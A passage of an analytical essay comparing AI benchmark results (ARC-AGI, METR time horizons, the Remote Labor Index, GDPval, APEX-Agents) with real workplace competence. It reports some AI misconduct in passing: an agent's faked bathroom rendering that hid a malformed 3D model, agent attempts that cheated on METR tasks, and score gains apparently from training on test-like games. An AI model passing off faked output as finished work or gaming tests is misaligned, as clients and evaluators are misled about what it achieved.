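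Earlier tests in the series stayed difficult for longer. ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that connects them, appeared in 2019 and remained hard until 2024. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, came out in March 2025. The winner of that year's competition, a specialised system built on a small model, scored 24 percent, and by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 percent. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50 to 99.9 percent in about six months. These gains make it hard to treat a current failure as a sign of something language models can never do.

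Sceptics are also right that new gaps keep turning up. ARC Prize is working on a fourth test, and MathArena found in 2026 that most leading models would try to prove a false theorem. But people who design tests look for tasks that models fail and discard the ones they pass. Failures found this way show that models have weak spots but not how common those are, just as a company's announced successes don't show how often its models fail. It would help to know how long designers have to search to find an easy task that the best models can't do, but nobody seems to have measured this.

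A developer can also close a gap by generating thousands of games that resemble a test and training a model on them, which raises the score without improving the model at much else. ARC Prize believes this happened with its first two tests, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that used the correct numbers for ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. To prevent a repeat, the foundation made the non-public games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. It regards Astra's score as meaningful progress in generalisation, though outsiders can't inspect what Astra was trained on.

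Two smaller models did far worse on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 than on the static ones of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, but only 2.55 on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0, 61.3 and 2.82 percent. Skill at static puzzles evidently doesn't bring skill at interactive ones, even within a series by the same designers. The gap between static and interactive scores has closed only for the strongest models, so a business that uses a cheaper one may still encounter it.

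The two replies are compatible. Models improve quickly on a weakness once someone has measured it, but a new model will probably have other weaknesses that nobody has measured yet. The speed of improvement matters more for forecasts. An employer deciding whether to use today's model has to worry about the unknown weaknesses, because the model must handle unfamiliar situations at work as they arise, without six months for developers to improve it first.

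The games may also have been unusually easy for AI systems to improve at. ARC Prize describes them as deterministic, with fixed goals, and says that reaching top scores on the test does not prove that a system has human-level general intelligence. A program can immediately check whether a player has finished a level, which makes it easy to train AI systems by rewarding them for finishing levels. Success is harder to judge in a shop, because customers may lie and a discount that pleases a customer today may ruin the shop's profit margin by the end of the month.

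## Performance as tasks get longer

Running a shop for a month takes far longer than any contest. An olympiad problem takes about 100 minutes, while someone with a job may have to fix problems in June caused by a choice she made in March. If ability declines as tasks get longer, a medal is weak evidence of ability on tasks that take more than an afternoon.

Early results on long tasks from the research organisation METR gave this objection some support. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but to struggle with stringing many steps together. But METR's later results are now the main reason to think the objection is losing force.

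### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take seconds. One of the longest is to write payment software that copes with several currencies and time zones, which takes experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes, as Marcus notes in *The latest AI scaling graph*. The method has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task as fast as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (One very slow attempt affects a geometric mean less than an ordinary average.)
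2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, usually with the same instructions and tools as the people. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for attempts that cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which it crosses 80.

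Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

$$\log\left(\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}\right)=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t,$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. A higher $\alpha$ means a more capable agent, and $\beta$ is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles.

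At a 50 percent success rate, the odds are even and their logarithm is 0, so the 50 percent horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At 80 percent, there are four successes for every failure. Since $\log 4\approx 1.39$, the 80 percent horizon is $2^{(\alpha-1.39)/\beta}$. An agent with $\alpha=4$ and $\beta=0.5$ would have a 50 percent horizon of 256 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 37 minutes.

As in Wei's ladder, task length is the time a person would take, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. That person is new to the project, like a freelancer or new hire, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task counts as long only if people can't easily split it up. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.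 By the same rule, the nine-hour IMO counts as six 90-minute tasks.

### From minutes to a working week

METR's first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated the 50 percent horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates were within the margins of error of the old ones (METR, 2026).

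| Model | Date | 50 percent horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | about 4 minutes | Larger set |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes | Larger set, before the correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 320 minutes | Larger set, before the correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | about 12 hours | Larger set, corrected |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | Larger set, corrected |
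| GPT-6 Astra | Released September 2026 | about a working week | New set of November 2026 |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The jump from 320 minutes to 12 hours is slightly larger than it looks, because only the 12-hour figure includes the correction.

That jump may still be partly noise. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). To place a model on the curve, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, but Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks METR had. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

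In November METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the update's figure for GPT-6 Astra by way of The Information, and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because few people will spend a week or more on a task just to be timed. The last row of the table is therefore less reliable than the others, though it fits them well. Growth from 214 minutes to 40 hours in 13 months is one doubling every 3.7 months.

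### Why the 80 percent horizon is so much shorter

An agent that fails half the time isn't much use to most employers, so the 80 percent horizon is closer to what they need. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of work. Its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is then $e^{-\lambda t}$ for some constant $\lambda$, and

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}}=\frac{-\ln 0.8}{-\ln 0.5}\approx\frac{0.223}{0.693}\approx 0.32.$$

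The 80 percent horizon should be about 32 percent of the 50 percent horizon, but the measured 80 percent horizons are shorter than that. The first two rows below use METR's original set of tasks. The 80 percent figure for GPT-5 is the one that tdko, a forum user, quoted when the model came out.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon if failure were equally likely every minute | Measured 80 percent horizon | Measured ratio |
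|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | at most 19% |

Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is more than double GPT-5's, but its 80 percent horizon is only two minutes longer. METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon has a margin of error from under 2 hours to over 20, so one model's ratio of 80 percent horizon to 50 percent horizon is weak evidence. But the ratio is well below 32 percent for all three models, and 32 percent is what we would expect if the chance of failure stayed constant throughout a task.

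The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for an AI system. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of two kinds of task, with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours on one and 30 minutes on the other. Within each kind, the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute, so its 80 percent horizon is 32 percent of its 50 percent horizon. For the mixture, the 50 percent horizon is about 97 minutes and the 80 percent horizon about 20, a ratio of 21 percent. The ratio is lower because the harder tasks reduce the success rate even at short lengths, while the agent still completes many of the easier ones at long lengths.

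Results from repeated attempts support this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, six attempts at the same task would have had the same result only about 3 percent of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83 percent of cases, a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 percent if task length alone had determined the odds of success. An agent that became less likely to fail as it worked would also have a wide gap between its two horizons, but its attempts at any one task would not have the same result so often.

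An agent with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at about 50 percent of two-hour tasks overall, but it will do some of them every time and others never. A manager can't tell which from their length. Once she has found the kinds of task the agent can do, she can rely on it for those far more than the 50 percent figure suggests.

Many jobs need a success rate above 80 percent. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. If failure were equally likely in every minute of a task, the 99 percent horizon would be 1.45 percent of the 50 percent horizon, or about 14 minutes for a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours. The true figure could well be lower, given how far the 80 percent horizons fall below the values this formula gives.

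### Contest mathematics and computer use

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison from METR's own tasks to existing benchmarks, using a version of the method that works with less detailed data. In July 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in contest mathematics, science questions, competitive programming and METR's software tasks. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, a few minutes at most, on tasks that required operating a computer through its screen. Horizons grew at similar rates in these fields but more slowly in self-driving.

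This comparison between fields is more relevant than the main series to what a contest medal shows. Horizons in contest mathematics were among the longest, so anyone who assumed the same horizon for computer use would have overestimated it by a factor of 40 or more. The direction of change in contest mathematics was a better guide to computer use than the level. If horizons double every four months, a gap of 40 to 100 times is a lag of about two years. METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

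Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty between fields. When MathArena tested o3 on the 2025 IMO, the model scored 7 out of 42 points, although its time horizon on software tasks was already slightly longer than an olympiad problem takes. For some kinds of tasks, length hardly predicts success, so a time horizon has little meaning. METR found only a weak connection between length and success on questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 paper by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

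### The trend and the length objection

Proponents think task horizons are growing fast enough to make the length objection obsolete. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and suggested that artificial general intelligence might be about three years away. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing. The November doubling time of 3.6 months does not yet show a slowdown.

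Wei estimated that a research result takes about 1,500 hours. Task length would have to double a little over five times to reach that from a 40-hour week, which would take about 19 months at the current rate, or three years at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. At either rate, the shortness of the tasks tested will soon be a poor reason to doubt that AI systems can do long projects. It is already a weak reason for software tasks with clear instructions, because METR has tested these directly and there is no need to extrapolate from contests.

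Marcus praised the care that went into METR's first set of tasks but thought it was a mistake to measure a problem's difficulty by the time an expert needs for it. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption and found it mostly sound for METR's software tasks, with one large exception: tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

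Their reanalysis still shows the overall rise. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled results almost matched METR's chart. The extrapolation is less secure, because they see no reason why the same relationship should hold for tasks longer than those in the data. Tasks of 500 hours might be barely harder than tasks of 50 hours, or much harder.

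Another complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several ways in which METR's tasks differ from real ones, all of which METR had acknowledged. A program can score every task, which leaves little room for judgement. No other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. The tasks therefore leave out much of what the shop-keeping agents struggled with. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program does. It says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

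The November update tried to include some of what was missing. In one new task, models had to design tests of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving here too. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are still too few tasks of this kind to draw a trend line.

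Naam claims the largest gap between tidy tasks and real ones in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. At 80 percent success, the models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an increase Naam made to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

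Part of that difference comes from whose time is measured. METR times newcomers, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. That leaves a factor of three or four to be explained by the messiness of real work and errors in the extrapolation. The extrapolation relies on a general capability index because METR's chart had no reliable values for the newest models.

If the gap stayed at about 33 times, real work would lag the chart by five doublings, or a year and a half at the current rate, and the proponents would be wrong only about the timing. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. A widening gap would be a serious problem for anyone who uses the chart to forecast when AI systems will do jobs. But his evidence covers only a few months at one company,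 which changed its method of measurement during the year.

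## Samples of professional work given to AI agents

Naam had to estimate the gap between tidy tasks and real work from two companies' internal figures. A more direct method is to give an AI agent the same instructions and files that a professional has already worked from, and have people judge whether the agent's work is as good. Employers do something similar when they ask applicants for a work sample. The method also comes close to the definition of job-level competence, because the judges can consider whether a client would accept the work.

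### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data, published the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers built it. They hired 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who had done an average of 89 earlier jobs, and bought examples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The researchers discarded more than half of the examples and added some projects from elsewhere. The final set has 240 projects, representing over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000.

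Each project has a written brief, the input files, and the product the professional delivered. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and work that takes months to evaluate or requires talking to people. They also left out back-end programming, because evaluators had to be able to inspect every product in a web browser. Leaving out conversation probably makes the index easier for AI agents, but leaving out back-end programming makes it harder.

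Evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and count it as a success if it satisfies the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards.

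Three people judge each product, and the majority decides. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that they agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but when nearly every product fails, evaluators will agree on most of them even if they disagree about the rest. Two people who each accepted a random 3 percent of the products would also agree about 94 percent of the time.

### From six projects to 38

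The results in this table are from Scale AI, and the number of projects follows from the percentages.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.50% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.80% | 38 |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives Fable 5 a score of 15.8 percent. Two newsletters, Import AI (2026) and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, gave a slightly higher score of 16.1 percent. That figure was provisional because evaluators could judge only 218 of the projects before the US government restricted access to the model, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains.

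The same page says that the best score "more than quadrupled in under eight months", which is confusing beside its other numbers. The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent is more than sixfold, and 15.8 percent is 3.8 times Opus 4.6's score of 4.17 percent. The phrase would fit a starting point of 3.75 percent, the score of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025.

Part of the rise came from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, report that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. In the July 2026 tests, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each product until it approved the work or the budget ran out. But Opus 4.5 had already been given much more time and software than the first agents, and it scored under 4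 percent. The three models tested in July had broadly the same setup, apart from a higher spending limit for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Most of the difference between 6 and 16 percent is therefore probably due to the models themselves.

With 240 projects, the margin of error for Fable 5 is between four and five percentage points. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the five-project difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be.

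Much higher scores followed in November. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's comparisons, the company's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 about 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 20.8 percent. If these figures hold up, the best score rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year. However, Anthropic makes two of the three models, and it is unclear who judged the models' work, although the choice of judge makes a big difference on this benchmark.

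### A bathroom, a ring and a singer's voice

One client had a scanned property plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean floor plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts, and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed and had no surface textures, so the picture would have misled anyone who used it to plan the building work.

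Fable 5 did better on this project and on one that asked for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Its ring looks good at first sight, but the prongs that hold the stone are crudely rounded. The Center for AI Safety judged that neither product would pass as finished work.

Agents did better when the client wanted a single, well-defined product. At launch, their successes were mostly in audio work, images for logos and advertisements, report writing and data retrieval. One kind of job they completed to a client's standard was vocal separation, in which the client supplies a recording and wants only the singer's voice. A specialised tool can do most of this job. The bathroom project, by contrast, required several products that all had to show the same room.

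Scale AI classed 45.6 percent of the failures at launch as poor quality and 35.7 percent as incomplete, for instance because a video stopped too early. Files were corrupt or unusable in 17.6 percent, and 14.8 percent were inconsistent, as when a house changed shape between two views. Some products had more than one fault. An agent that properly checked its own work would have noticed many of these faults.

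The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the evaluators with an AI agent that opens both products and decides whether a client would accept the new one. The center adjusted this AI judge until its overall acceptance rate on four older agents matched the human rate of 3.3 percent, then applied it to two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
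| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost correctly but made them look two to three times as capable as they were. The Center says this happened because judging a 3D model requires opening it in the right program and turning it around, which current agents do badly. An agent that can't operate the software won't discover that the bathroom picture is a fake. In Nvidia's proof-writing system, model graders similarly missed the same faults as the model that wrote the proofs.

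### What a success is worth

The automation rate counts a cheap logo and a $10,000 design project equally. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also measure "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls if a client always uses the cheapest acceptable producer. For a single agent it is

$$1-\frac{\sum \min\big(\text{cost}(H),\ \text{cost}(AI)\big)}{\sum \text{cost}(H)},$$

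where $\text{cost}(H)$ is the professional's price for a project and $\text{cost}(AI)$ is what the agent costs to run. If the agent fails, its cost counts as infinite, so the client pays the professional.

Suppose a client has ten projects at $200 each, and an agent that costs $50 per attempt completes one of them. The total cost falls from $2,000 to $1,850, an autoflation of 7.5 percent. But the formula leaves out the $450 spent on the nine failed attempts. Including it brings the total to $2,300, so trying the agent first makes the work 15 percent more expensive, not counting the cost of checking the agent's output.

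Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. Many runs presumably cost less, and prices fall quickly. Still, an agent with a low automation rate saves money only if the client can tell in advance which projects it will complete.

### Office tasks with much higher scores

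Other benchmarks give a very different impression of what AI agents can do. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total, and a typical task takes a professional about seven hours. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a price list while following international standards. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and can declare a tie.

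Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60 percent of these comparisons and tied 14 percent. People often add the two and quote 74 percent. A model exactly as good as the professionals, with the same share of ties, would have won 43 percent, for a combined score of 57 percent. The experts therefore preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the professionals' more often than not.

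APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, which take experts about two hours on average. The agent has to find what it needs among many irrelevant files. In one task, it has to decide whether the data exposed in a security breach count as personal data under European law, using a folder that also contains papers about another client and privacy laws from outside Europe. A language model marks the answer against a rubric of facts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30 percent. By June, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash had reached 49.6 percent and Claude Fable 5 45.0 percent.

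Agents' Last Exam is the newest and broadest of these benchmarks. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 1,490 task instances in 55 fields with help from more than 250 experts, although 323 of the instances still awaited a final check. Many of the tasks are projects that originally took an expert days or weeks. The agent works on a virtual computer with the software that professionals use, and a program scores the result against a reference version or a rubric.

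Reported pass rates on this benchmark differ widely because they cover different models and tasks. Sun and colleagues found an average full pass rate below 1 percent on the hardest tasks, across many combinations of model and harness. BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* gives rates of 24.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and 22.0 percent for Fable 5, two of the strongest models, on tasks of all levels. Even the best combination that Sun and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed fewer than half of the easiest tasks and fewer than 10 percent of the hardest. Fable 5 passed none of the hardest tasks.

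Scoring with a program avoids the cost of human judges, but it limits which tasks the benchmark can include. Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody could check the result objectively. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original. Clients presumably ask for new games more often than for exact copies.

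### Why one model can score 4 percent and another 74

In February 2026 the best scores were 4 percent on the RLI, 30 percent on APEX-Agents and 74 percent on OpenAI's GDPval. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* had earlier attributed the difference between the RLI and GDPval to the content and context of the tasks. Four features could explain the difference.

| | RLI | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
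| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Files supplied | Only what is needed | Many irrelevant ones | Only what is needed |
| Usual product | Images, video, audio, 3D models | A short text | Documents and spreadsheets |
| How products are marked | Would a client accept it as equal to the professional's? | Against a list of facts | Which product does an expert prefer? |

Task length explains the differences in scores poorly, despite METR's results. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, but GDPval has the highest scores. When the Center for AI Safety sorted RLI projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Models failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and finished some that would take a person hours.

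The kind of product explains much more. GDPval and the RLI both supply only the necessary files and compare the result with a professional's, yet their best scores were 70 points apart. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which language models are good at. Most RLI projects produce something to look at or listen to, and models were still weak at vision, as their *BabyVision* scores showed. The available software also hindered the agents. Brand and Burnham note that Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux computers used in the tests, so the agents had to use weaker substitutes.

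Irrelevant files probably account for part of the gap between APEX-Agents and GDPval. Mercor's experts also revised the APEX-Agents tasks to be hard for language models, which probably accounts for another part.

Results also depend on how the work is graded. An expert asked which of two reports she prefers may choose the one that reads better, and Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about whether GDPval's experts judged as a paying customer would. A preference also doesn't show how bad the losing work was. If a model loses 26 percent of comparisons, its work in those cases might be slightly less polished than the professional's, or it might contain an error that would make the client lose a lawsuit.

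### Contest rank and work rank

Several models have taken both olympiads and work samples. For the 2025 IMO scores in this table, the model chose the best of 32 attempts at each problem. Fable 5's IMO score is the best of several runs by Cline.

| Model | Olympiad score | RLI | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 21% (IMO 2025) | 2.1% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% (IMO 2025) | 0.8% | |
| GPT-5 | 38% (IMO 2025) | 1.7% | |
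| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% (USAMO 2026) | 4.2% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% (USAMO 2026) | | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% (USAMO 2026) | 6.3% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 98% (IMO 2026) | 15.8% | 45% |

Overall, the table supports the optimists. Later models do better at both olympiads and professional work, and the three models tested on the 2026 US olympiad rank in the same order on APEX-Agents. However, as with the correlations across benchmarks, developers may simply have improved both from one generation to the next.

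The olympiad results are a much less reliable guide to the size of the differences, since they suggest far larger gains than the samples of professional work show. From Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5, the olympiad score more than doubled, while the score on APEX-Agents rose by about a quarter. On the RLI, the number of projects rose from 10 to 15, which could be chance.

GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both scored 98 percent, though in different contests, but Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many freelance projects as GPT-5.5. Among the three models from 2025, Grok 4 was the worst at mathematics and the best at freelance work. That reversal means very little because the models completed only two, four and five projects.

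The ranking of AI models also varies between work samples. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 on the RLI and APEX-Agents but narrowly lost to it on Agents' Last Exam. Gemini 3.5 Flash beat both on APEX-Agents, using more than three times as many tokens as Fable 5. Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier and larger Gemini model, had completed only three freelance projects. If results on one work sample only imperfectly predict results on another, a mathematics contest is unlikely to predict all of them well.

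### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

Averaging many agent benchmarks wouldn't solve this problem, because most of them test similar work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) took tasks from 43 agent benchmarks and used a language model to match them with the US government's classification of occupations. People checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90 percent of the time.

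The researchers found that the tasks are concentrated mostly in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6 percent of American workers. By their estimate, managers do 88 percent of their tasks digitally, but management accounts for only 1.4 percent of the benchmark tasks. Legal work accounts for 0.3 percent, and architecture and engineering for 0.7 percent, although about 70 percent of the work in these fields is digital. The tasks rarely involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. GDPval had the broadest coverage of any single benchmark.

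Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance toward programming mainly to convenience. Programming tasks, like contest problems, are easy to state, and a computer can check the answers. Many agent benchmarks are therefore more like contests than readers might expect from their names, and a high average score on them is weaker evidence of ability in management or law than it seems.

The imbalance may also affect which abilities improve. Sun and colleagues argue that a field tends to progress faster once it has a widely used test with checkable answers, because developers then have a target. If they are right, good benchmarks for legal work would help produce better AI lawyers, and the present gaps exist partly because nobody has tried very hard to close them yet.

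### Would a perfect score mean that AI could do the job?

Brand and Burnham expect progress on the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents to come with real usefulness, but argue that even very high scores would not mean that AI could take over an occupation. In all three benchmarks, the agent receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. An employee also has to find out what her manager wants, respond to comments on a draft, and take account of company policies that nobody mentioned. None of the three benchmarks has suppliers or customers who respond to the agent, although even the simulated vending-machine business does.

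They compare the likely effect to what has happened in programming. The job would change a great deal but not disappear, with professionals delegating more of the work and spending more of their time planning it and checking the results.

The argument is strongest for jobs inside a company, where much of the necessary knowledge is never written down. It is weaker for freelancers, who do receive a brief from a stranger and return a file. But their projects were messier than the versions in the RLI. When a brief was unclear or a file was missing, Mazeika and colleagues went back to the freelancer and filled the gap before giving the project to any agent. The agent therefore starts with answers that the freelancer may have had to get from the client, much as an exam question gives a doctor facts that a real patient would leave out. The projects are also a sample of past demand. OpenAI's *Work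 at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients are already asking for different things.

If agents could complete any self-contained task, a company might reorganise its work into such tasks and employ far fewer people. This seems plausible for some kinds of work, and a benchmark can't rule it out. But somebody would still have to write complete briefs and catch errors such as a faked bathroom. If that took nearly as long as doing the work, the company would gain little from the agents, even if they had a perfect score on the benchmark.

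## Experiments and records from real workplaces

Researchers have to study people at work to find out how much time they spend briefing AI systems and correcting the systems' output. Software is the best field to study because programmers adopted AI early and their projects have detailed records of every change. Contest programming is also similar enough to paid programming for the two to be compared. OpenAI's systems have won at the ICPC and AtCoder finals, so if contest skill carries over to any job, it should carry over to programming.

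Unlike contestants, professional programmers mostly change large programs that other people will have to maintain. They submit each change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague reviews before merging it into the shared code.

### The trial that found a slowdown

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers completed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, in large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help to improve). They had worked on these projects for an average of five years. After a programmer had described a task and forecast how long it would take, the equivalent of a coin toss decided whether she could use AI for it. The researchers then estimated

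$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}}-1.$$

The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI. The margin of error ran from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of almost 40 percent.

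Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons for the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. They also knew a lot about their projects that nobody had written down, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Contestants don't have this advantage, because they all see the problem for the first time.

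The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The programmers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and 3.7 Sonnet scored below 5 percent at that spring's US olympiad, so the trial can't show whether a medal-level model would have helped. The programmers' mistake about their own speed remains more relevant, because people still often judge AI tools by asking users how much time the tools save.

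### Why METR couldn't simply repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time the returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 percent less. Both margins of error include zero. METR (2026) calls the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the speedup, mainly because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that the coin toss assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made programmers less willing to take part.

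A trial can miss most of the speedup from AI if participants leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take five hours by hand. AI saves 5 percent of the time on eight of them and 80 percent on the other two. Using AI for everything would cut her total from 50 hours to 40, a saving of 20 percent. If she keeps those two tasks out of the trial because she would hate to do them by hand, the trial will show a saving of only 5 percent.

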